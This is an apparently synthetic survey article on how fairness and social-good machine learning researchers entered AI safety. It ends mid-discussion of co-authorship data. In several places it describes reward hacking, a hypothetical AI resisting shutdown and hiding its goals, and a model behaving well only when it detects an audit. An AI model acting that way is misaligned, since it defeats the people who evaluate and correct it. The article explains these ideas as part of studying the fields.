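# How researchers from machine learning for social good and from FAccT entered AI safety

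## The communities before large language models

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that pursue the wrong goals, misuse, and loss of human control. AI ethics is research on harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions that nobody is accountable for. In the 2010s, mostly different people worked on the two, at different meetings and with different funders. From about 2020, some researchers who had worked on algorithmic fairness, or had applied machine learning to climate change, conservation or public services, moved into AI safety, which was then only a few years old as a field. They also took up the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

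### From the FAT/ML workshops to FAccT

The fairness community traces its meetings to a one-day workshop that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held in Montreal on 12 December 2014. The workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. The organisers were responding to a White House review of big data from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it. The questions in the NeurIPS programme entry were largely computational: which formal properties capture fairness, how to keep a classifier accurate without discriminatory bias, and how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who attended, wrote on the blog mathbabe that in 2011 she had known nobody who was thinking about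 such questions (*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014).

The workshop reached its fifth edition in 2018, by FAT/ML's count. In February of that year, a larger conference, FAT*, opened at New York University. Sebastian Benthall explained in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that the asterisk is a wildcard, because the conference was meant to extend beyond machine learning to law and the social sciences. About 450 people attended, and the organisers accepted a quarter of the submissions, according to the following year's FAT* call for papers. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and changed its name to ACM FAccT right after its 2020 meeting.

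Much of the early research grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and followed the defendants for two years. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* make a small worked example:

- Of 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 above "low" risk, a false positive rate of 45%.
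- Of 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 349 above "low" risk, a rate of 23%.

The same table shows a much smaller racial gap when defendants are grouped by their rating instead of by whether they reoffended. Among defendants rated above "low", 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe, the vendor, defended COMPAS on roughly this ground, and Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blamed ProPublica's finding on faulty statistics.

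Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides could both be reading the data correctly. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false positive rate then follows:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from arithmetic. If a share p of a group reoffends, the share of the group correctly rated high-risk is p(1 − FNR). Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share mistakenly rated high-risk, and dividing the result by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in both groups would have false positive rates of 49% and 30%. As long as base rates differ and prediction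 is imperfect, a score with the same PPV in both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters more, and Chouldechova stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which statistics alone cannot settle.

Problems of this sort dominated the conference's first years. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) coded the 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic and found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability. Some members criticised this concentration on fairness. About a third of the papers used interviews or other qualitative methods, so the work was not purely mathematical. One of the two best-paper awards in 2018 went to Chouldechova and co-authors for a case study of a risk model that screened calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.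 Such work is sociotechnical because it treats harm as a product of a system together with the people and institutions that use it.

### Gender Shades and the outside audit

An audit is a structured examination of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, often by outsiders. The study that later auditors most often took as their model, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), appeared at the 2018 conference. It tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru had reason to suspect that the standard test sets hid errors, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

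Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through the public interfaces of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, without access to the models or the training data. The systems had the following error rates:

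| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A vendor quoting only the bottom row could have called the product ready for sale. A breakdown by sex alone, or by skin type alone, would not have shown how heavily the errors fell on one group. Image quality could also have explained the pattern, since the European portraits were sharper than some of the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking separately at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the range of skin types was wide, and the pattern held. They were more cautious about the cause, because darker skin might itself cause the errors or might go along with face shapes and styles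 of dress that were rare in the training data.

They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit's publication, and by August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the audit had not covered, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women that August. Public naming probably contributed to the improvement, but there is no earlier figure for Amazon, so the comparison is only suggestive.

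### Machine learning for social good

Researchers in machine learning for social good wanted to use the technology for public benefit, while fairness researchers mostly examined uses that others had chosen. One root of the work was computational sustainability, which took shape around Carla Gomes at Cornell University from 2008, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It applied optimisation and machine learning to problems such as which parcels of land to buy for a wildlife corridor. Another was the Data Science for Social Good fellowships, which began at the University of Chicago in 2013. Small teams of students spent a summer working on a problem brought by a government agency or charity. A team might build a model to help a city decide which homes to inspect first.

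Climate Change AI came later and grew faster. David Rolnick, Priya Donti and Lynn Kaack founded it in June 2019 as a volunteer organisation to support work at the intersection of climate change and machine learning. Its founding document was a long survey, *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, by 22 authors from 16 institutions. On the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 16* (2019), a podcast episode about the survey, Rolnick said it grew out of conversations with Yoshua Bengio and others at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Donti had joined after a lunch on the subject that Rolnick organised at NeurIPS. Rolnick also said machine learning researchers were "desperate to do good" with their skills but unsure how.

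Donti's example of the work was forecasting for electricity grids. The power supplied to a grid has to match the power drawn from it at every moment, but wind, sunshine and demand all vary. A model that combines weather records, past consumption and satellite images of cloud can predict supply and demand better, and grid operators can then keep fewer fossil-fuel plants running in reserve. Success means a better forecast and, indirectly, lower emissions. Such indirect benefits can take a long time to arrive. Kelly Kochanski, Donti's co-author, pointed out that new science takes years to enter climate predictions, and that the predictions have no effect until somebody acts on them. Climate Change AI itself warns that machine learning is no "silver bullet" and should not divert attention from other measures.

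### AI safety up to 2020

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the young field of AI safety a research agenda that ordinary machine learning researchers could use. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world systems, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

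- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** Trying out new ways to mop is useful, unless one of them puts a wet mop into a socket.
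- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the first two problems, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right but takes too many resources to check often. The last two come from how the system learns. Simple repairs tend to fail. Penalising a robot for any difference between the present state of a room and its starting state can prevent side effects, but it also makes the robot resist changes that other people make. It works better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but this fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box and would drop it by doing nothing.

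Experiments at this stage were small. *Concrete Problems* mostly proposed experiments, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned several of the problems into simple simulated environments in which an agent moves around a grid. Two learning algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed where that reward left out something the designer wanted. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had any mechanism for detecting the omission. These experiments demonstrated how failures could arise, but the systems involved did not harm anyone.

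The engineering work followed an older, more philosophical discussion. Amodei and colleagues credited the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California with early work on the risks of superintelligent AI, but noted that neither had done much with modern machine learning. Both had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Many of them came to rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity. The movement brought recruits and money to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker associated with the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites scholars who think these ties narrowed the field by breeding ideological sameness and shutting out people outside the group.

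### Three communities with common members

The table sets out what was typical of each community around 2019. There were exceptions in every cell.

| | FAccT | Machine learning for social good | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Systems already in use on people | A public problem, such as emissions | Learning agents, present and future |
| Evidence | Error rates by group, audits, interviews, legal analysis | Forecast accuracy, results with a partner organisation | Arguments, mathematics, small simulations |
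| Funding | Universities, foundations, technology companies | Public research grants, philanthropy, volunteers' time | Company laboratories, donors close to effective altruism |
| Publication | Its own ACM conference | Workshops at machine learning conferences, journals of the applied field | Preprints, machine learning conferences, online forums |

Funding separated the two communities less clearly than partisans on either side sometimes suggest. Google and Facebook both helped to pay for the first FAT* conference, alongside the MacArthur Foundation, and Google employed three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*. The communities differed more sharply in their evidence. Fairness researchers could point to a defendant or a misclassified face, while safety researchers were usually reasoning about systems that did not yet exist.

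Some people were nevertheless active in more than one community. Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, both joined Climate Change AI's advisory board after signing a 2015 open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. Amodei and colleagues listed that letter among the earlier calls for safety research. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, also produced the podcast on which Rolnick and Donti explained their survey.

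The questions overlapped as well. Amodei and colleagues named fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems and expected "fruitful intersection" with their own. To study distributional shift, they proposed training a speech recognition system on a standard dataset, then testing whether it could detect its own failures on noisy or accented speech. A FAccT researcher could have run nearly the same test as a study of discrimination against people with accents. When Laufer and colleagues asked FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers which further values the conference should take up, safety was among the answers, though only 36 people replied to that question.

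A researcher can "enter" AI safety by taking a new job, taking up a new question or only having their work relabelled. Someone who leaves a university group working on criminal-justice scores to test frontier models for a company has a new job, and staff pages will show it. Someone else may stay in the same post and start studying whether a language model deceives its users, a change visible in their publications but not in their job history. A third person may go on measuring error rates by group exactly as before while an employer, a funder or a conference begins to classify the work as safety. Counting these cases together can suggest a large migration even when few people changed what they do.

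## Three accounts of the movement into safety

Participants in these debates disagree about how to describe the movement into safety. On the continuity account, fairness researchers who took up AI safety were continuing their existing work, because a biased risk score and an uncontrolled model do harm for much the same reasons. On the displacement account, safety had more money and better connections, and it drew people, attention and vocabulary away from ethics. On the new-problem account, advanced AI poses a danger that fairness researchers had not studied, so anyone who moved had to change subjects.

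Hardly any of these accounts follow individual careers. They are arguments about how two fields are related, and readers have to infer what each one implies about the people who moved.

### Continuity: one problem, two fields

The most concrete case for continuity starts from accident reports. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot, found real failures that fitted the descriptions, and looked at what had gone wrong. They wrote the paper at New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. It went online in 2024, but its references stop at 2020.

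Their example of unsafe exploration was self-driving cars that learn on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had the kind of supervision a safety researcher might recommend. Managers could review how operators had behaved on past trips but "rarely did so", and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash partly on an "inadequate safety culture". A working safety feature also went unused in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016. The car could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky, so it neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have overridden the car, a property that safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but relied too heavily on the automation to be ready.

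Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight, the problem of objectives that require too many resources to check often, with a cancer adviser that IBM built on its Watson system for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help in the clinic. Raji and Dobbe also blame the project's end on Watson's failure to account for a 2018 cancer drug. That cannot be right, since they cite a 2017 report that the hospital had already ended its partnership with IBM, but their point about substitute data does not depend on this claim.

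Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is Netflix's contest to improve its recommendations, in which the company exposed subscribers' viewing records and subscribers sued. When a company knows about a harm and accepts it, the harm is not unexpected, so it falls outside Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident. Raji and Dobbe therefore wanted the people affected by a system to help set its safety requirements, along with its developers.

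If this is right, someone who has spent years studying how courts or hospitals misuse a score already knows a good part of what makes AI dangerous. Dobbe later moved to Delft University of Technology and continued the criticism there. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the same criticism to the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of evidence.

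The argument reached a wider scientific audience in July 2023, when *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. By including potential dangers, they extended the claim from systems already in use to the ones that worry safety researchers most. That November, Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes as putting safety researchers in conversation with researchers on fairness and accountability.

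Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made a similar case to the British government in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, when the government was hiring technical experts ahead of its first AI Safety Summit. Their examples come from older technologies. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and the resulting cars kill women at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, were inaccurate on darker skin and failed to show dangerously low levels during the COVID pandemic. Vallor and Luger also credit mixed teams of computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and civil-society groups with building the main tools of AI safety, audits and red-teaming. They say red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses, came from cybersecurity, so responsible-AI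 researchers adapted it rather than inventing it.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the picture of two opposed camps is misleading. People also disagree about whether AI companies hold too much power, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether countries are racing each other, and they combine their answers in many ways. Their opinions therefore don't fit neatly into the stereotypes, in which people in ethics supposedly care about discrimination and inequality, see the causes as social and dismiss recent excitement about AI as hype, while people in safety supposedly care about extinction, see the causes as technical and take their motives from effective altruism. The paper also argues against calling discrimination a "near-term" problem and loss of control a "long-term" one, because discrimination will last for the foreseeable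 future and loss of control could do serious harm within a decade.

With opinions this mixed, a fairness researcher could take a job in safety without having changed their views. Bristow and colleagues think progress in one field is likely to be progress in the other, but they mostly assert this without showing it. They also left their commentators anonymous and withheld seven references because the subject was sensitive, so readers cannot check the claims that rest on those references.

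The boldest version of the continuity account relies on a broad definition of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI should compete on their merits, with no arbitrary line between bias or privacy and the subjects that safety researchers have traditionally favoured. This is a reasonable proposal for a conference or a funder, but it is less useful for studying careers, because it implies that fairness researchers were already doing AI safety and so could not have moved into it.

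The best reply to the continuity account draws on a concession by Bristow and colleagues that the disagreement arguably stems in part from how likely people think uncontrollable AI systems are. Safety researchers take the possibility seriously, while ethics researchers mostly think it negligible. None of the systems in Raji and Dobbe's cases was working against the people in charge of it. A diligent manager at Uber could have seen from the recordings that operators were not watching the road, but a manager reviewing a model that hides its abilities might see nothing wrong, however good the safety culture. Raji and Dobbe also left out reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by gaming the measure of success. Of the problems on the original list, this is the one where diligence alone seems least likely to help. Their study can show that a technical vocabulary is incomplete, but because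 they chose cases to fit the descriptions, it cannot show how often institutions, rather than machines, are the main cause of failure.

### Displacement: people, words and money

Lazar and Nelson also offer evidence for the displacement account. They wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Someone who lost a job in trust and safety and found one in AI safety would look like a convert, even though the employer's decision had led to the move.

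Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, grew out of a group of older movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their 2024 paper. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members and, according to Gebru and Torres, a hope that technology will carry humanity into a radically better state.

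Torres argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit explains why Google or Microsoft put billions of dollars into AI companies, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In Torres's account, the founders believed that superintelligence would bring either utopia or, by default, destruction, and AI safety grew from the same belief. The purpose of AI safety, on this reading, is to make the project of building superintelligence succeed. Torres says that "even the most extreme doomers are pro-AGI" and object only that the world is not ready. A fairness researcher who joins a safety team would then be helping a project that many people in ethics reject, whatever their intentions.

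Torres also warns that in this literature an "existential catastrophe" can include a failure to reach the hoped-for future, and "humanity" can include successors that are no longer human. Newcomers who join to prevent extinction may therefore mean something different by it than their colleagues do. Torres spent ten years in the movement, much of it on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics, the reverse of the move usually discussed.

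How the safety community recruits is the subject of *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors. They treat the field as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask what practices keep it going. Their method is to analyse four places where those practices can be seen:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
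- safety research papers
- prize competitions

They conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Their introduction describes an imaginary student who wants to work on the ethics of technology, joins a campus reading group, picks up its ideas about extinction, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers in the evenings.

Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his Future Fund. Some of the money went to computer science professors, who could use it to buy out a semester of teaching. Ahmed thought they saw it as an ordinary grant. Other people told Ahmed, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who co-edited the journal issue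 in which both papers appeared, described a funnel that draws in scientists and policy staff. He estimated that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

The imaginary student never had a career in ethics to leave. Much of the displacement may have consisted of young people who would once have gone into fairness research but went into safety from the start. A count of established researchers who changed fields would miss them. Ahmed and co-authors say they do not examine the ethics community in depth, so their study cannot show that safety's recruits would otherwise have joined it.

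The change in vocabulary is easier to see. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination and independent audits under the heading of safe and effective systems. A year later, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety in a speech to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Supporters of continuity could count the speech as a success. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, saw a danger in it because it tied policy to the idea of "safe AI" even while acknowledging present harms.

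Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the idea that one community split. Her July 2023 post, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, rejects that description, since fairness research and AI safety had never been one community. Bristow and colleagues cite her view that AI will probably harm elites only after it has harmed everybody else, which would explain why elites see extinction as the risk that matters. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, "AI safety" has no clear object either, and researchers who adopt the phrase have already conceded that AI is a coherent category.

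Critics of Gebru and Torres doubt that such a broad label explains much. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether it "actually tell[s] us anything" about the people to whom it is applied. Torres partly agrees, saying that many employees of these companies reject the ideas or are unaware of them, and that some contacts at DeepMind are openly critical. Bristow and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept, such as justice, and particular conceptions of it. Someone can reject a conception of AI safety that leads to a post-human utopia and still want powerful systems to be safe. The movement's history does explain where much of the field's early money came from, but showing that ethics lost out as a result would require comparing the two fields over time.

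### New problem: a different subject

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, says his heart is mostly on the safety side, though he has also taught AI ethics. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, draws the boundary of safety narrowly. It is mainly about AI that could rival humanity for control of the world, while bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use belong to ethics. His case that the first of these is real has three premises:

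1. It is possible to build a machine that far surpasses people in the abilities needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and it would be odd if that search had found the best possible design.
2. People could build such a machine fairly soon. A well-known forecast from 2020 put the median date about three decades away, and by 2024 people around the leading laboratories often spoke of less than ten years.
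3. Unless somebody makes sure that the machine's goals closely match human values, it may have quite different goals and put them first.

The third premise rests on two further ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. A machine built around paperclips will make more of them if it stays switched on, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing its goal. It may also do better by hiding that goal until it is strong enough to resist. Häggström acknowledges that the framework is not proven the way a theorem is, but he thinks it has withstood more than a decade of criticism.

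Hidden aims in a model would be a serious problem for a researcher trained in audits. Buolamwini and Gebru could trust the error rates they measured in face classifiers because the classifiers had no aims that could make them behave differently under test. An advanced model might have such aims. If it detects an audit and behaves well only during the audit, a larger or more representative test set will not expose it. Häggström describes such concealment as an increasingly difficult obstacle to evaluating frontier models.

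Safety researchers often rank the two sets of risks explicitly. In 17 interviews with safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. The interviewer warned that everyone interviewed already accepted to some degree that AI could threaten human existence, and that the write-up was a personal interpretation, not a survey. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how insiders set priorities than of what AI researchers in general believe, for which they are poor evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also said that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added that those harms "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting that ending when they quoted Hinton.

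Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people in ethics, while safety researchers seldom objected to ethics work itself. He had expected such calls from both sides. Bristow and colleagues describe safety less favorably, reporting that people there dismissed fairness concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. The asymmetry Häggström found may also arise because a group that believes it is losing money and attention has more reason to complain about its competitors than a group that is gaining them.

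Some critics reject the premises. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Others object that safety researchers put numbers on catastrophes without evidence and do not explain how AI would cause them. Häggström replies that the critics rarely offer a full counter-argument, and he suggests psychological reasons for their doubts. He calls this part of his essay speculative, and it has no bearing on whether the risk exists.

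A stronger reply grants all three premises but denies that they call for a separate field. Even a perfect test for hidden aims needs people to run it, people to read the result and someone with the authority to stop a release. Uber had the equivalent of the test but nobody in those roles. A field that recruits mainly from its own forums may be slow to notice that it needs them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers on existential risk, by building their own intellectual world, left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

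Häggström ends by asking the two fields to unite. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022, soon after users had learned to get round ChatGPT's safeguards against racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander argued that AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs", and that people who want less racist systems now and people who fear being killed by later ones both need that control. This is close to the continuity account, but the common ground is technical control. Raji and Dobbe would say that control by the developer is only part of safety.

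### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand. Yoshua Bengio signed it, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) records. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

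The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of increasingly large language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected within days. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, and noted that their own paper had proposed them. But they wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says in its summary that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell, by then at the AI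 company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Supporters of continuity can point out that both texts support watermarks and blame developers for moving ahead without enough accountability. Supporters of displacement can point to the letter's citation of a paper from the fairness community, which lent authority to a message that the paper's writers rejected, and to the later press coverage, which mostly adopted the letter's framing. Those who think advanced AI is a new problem can point to the word "imagined", which the four writers of the reply put before the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". Their disagreement with the signatories was partly about facts, so an agreement to share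 attention more evenly would not have resolved it. The new-problem account explains the anger best, because the two sides agreed on several remedies and still could not support the same text.

The letter also offered a rough test of whether attention to safety comes at the expense of ethics. Häggström sets out the logic with two neighbouring fields. Suppose that all attention to AI's effects on society, C, divides into attention to safety, A, and attention to ethics, B. Then

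change in B = change in C − change in A

If newspapers print ten more articles on safety but only six more on the subject as a whole, they print four fewer on ethics. If the total instead rises by fifteen, they print five more on ethics. People who say that safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room" are assuming that the total hardly grows.

Häggström cites two early studies that suggest attention to AI ethics did grow. Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics through 2023 and found a substantial net increase after the spring, when the pause letter and a second open letter on extinction made headlines. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. Neither result is conclusive. Interest in every aspect of AI rose in 2023 after ChatGPT came out, and ethics might have gained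 still more without the letters. Attention is also easier to expand than a workforce. A newspaper can cover both subjects on the same day, but when a researcher leaves a fairness group for a safety team, the group has one fewer researcher until it finds a replacement.

### Four questions that divide the accounts

The accounts lead to different expectations about the people who moved.

| | Continuity | Displacement | New problem |
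|---|---|---|---|
| How many people moved? | Many, in both directions, with frequent joint work | Many, mostly out of ethics, along with recruits who never entered it | Few, because the subject needs different knowledge |
| Did they keep their questions inside new employers? | Yes | No, because employers' priorities prevailed | No, because they came to think other questions mattered more |
| Do their methods work on frontier models? | Yes, with some adaptation | Yes, but companies control how they are used | Partly, and least where a model hides its abilities |
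| Did their training hide important risks? | No, it revealed risks that safety researchers had missed | No, the supposedly hidden risks are mostly hype | Yes, above all loss of control |

Counts of people depend heavily on how the counter defines safety. Publication records will also underrepresent critics of safety if computer science venues reject their work. Metcalf told Hendrix that several papers in the special issue had struggled to get published because earlier reviewers thought them too negative about the community.

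Under both the displacement account and the new-problem account, we would expect people to have dropped their old questions, but for opposite reasons. A list of someone's papers before and after a move cannot show whether a manager or a change of mind was responsible. The person would have to say, and current employees may not feel free to do so. Some questions are probably easier than others to keep working on after a move. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with technologists, indicates that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on numbers and automation, while work based on lived experience did not. A researcher who measures error rates might therefore be able to keep their subject at a company where a colleague who collects testimony could not.

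Of the questions these accounts raise, whether the methods work is the easiest to test by experiment. An audit technique works if it finds faults in a frontier model that other tests miss, and researchers can compare techniques by planting a hidden fault in a model and seeing which ones find it. Such an experiment doesn't test what a company does with the finding, which is where Raji and Dobbe located the failure at Uber.

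Blind spots are the hardest to study because people cannot list the risks they have failed to notice. Häggström suggests that researchers used to analysing conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to take in a danger that would kill everyone alike. Vallor and Luger suggest that engineers used to technical problems overlook the people who will live with the product. Both are guesses about how training affects people. A fair test would be to take risks that have since materialised and check who warned of them, and who was in a position to but did not.

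## What publication records show about movement between the fields

If many fairness researchers have moved into AI safety, their names should appear on papers in both fields. Three recent studies compare the fields using large collections of papers. One maps who writes with whom, another examines how papers in each field treat the other, and the third counts what each field publishes. A slightly older study covers who writes about AI's effects on society. None of the four follows individual researchers over time, so they provide only indirect evidence about migration.

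### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, FAccT and the main language processing conferences. They kept a paper if it contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and a language model then judged it to be mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They defined safety broadly, to include robustness to unusual inputs and most methods for explaining how a model works, as well as loss of control.

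Their main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Here, a link joins two people who have written a paper together. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety and have all written with one another, which makes three links. Dev, Eva and Femi work on ethics and also have three links among them. If Carla and Dev have written a paper together too, six of the seven links join people in the same field, so homophily is 6/7, or about 86%.

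In the same network, three of the four links that involve a safety researcher stay within safety (75%), and the figure for ethics is the same. Both figures are lower than the overall one because the paper by Carla and Dev counts against each field separately but only once in the total.

This explains an oddity in the published results. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1% overall, but 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and an average of the two fields could not lie above both. They give no formula, but the toy calculation fits. Let S be the number of links within safety, E the number within ethics and X the number between the fields:

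overall = (S + E)/(S + E + X), safety = S/(S + X), ethics = E/(E + X)

The two lower figures imply about 28 links within safety and 21 within ethics for every 10 between the fields, so 49 of every 59 links, or 83.1%, join members of the same field. The formula also reproduces the other overall figures that Roytburg and Miller report, allowing for rounding. The 83.1% is far above the roughly 51% expected if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

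The formula handles only two groups, but Roytburg and Miller sorted authors into three. They call authors "pure" safety if their papers contain only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if their papers contain only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. They measured homophily among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27% are pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

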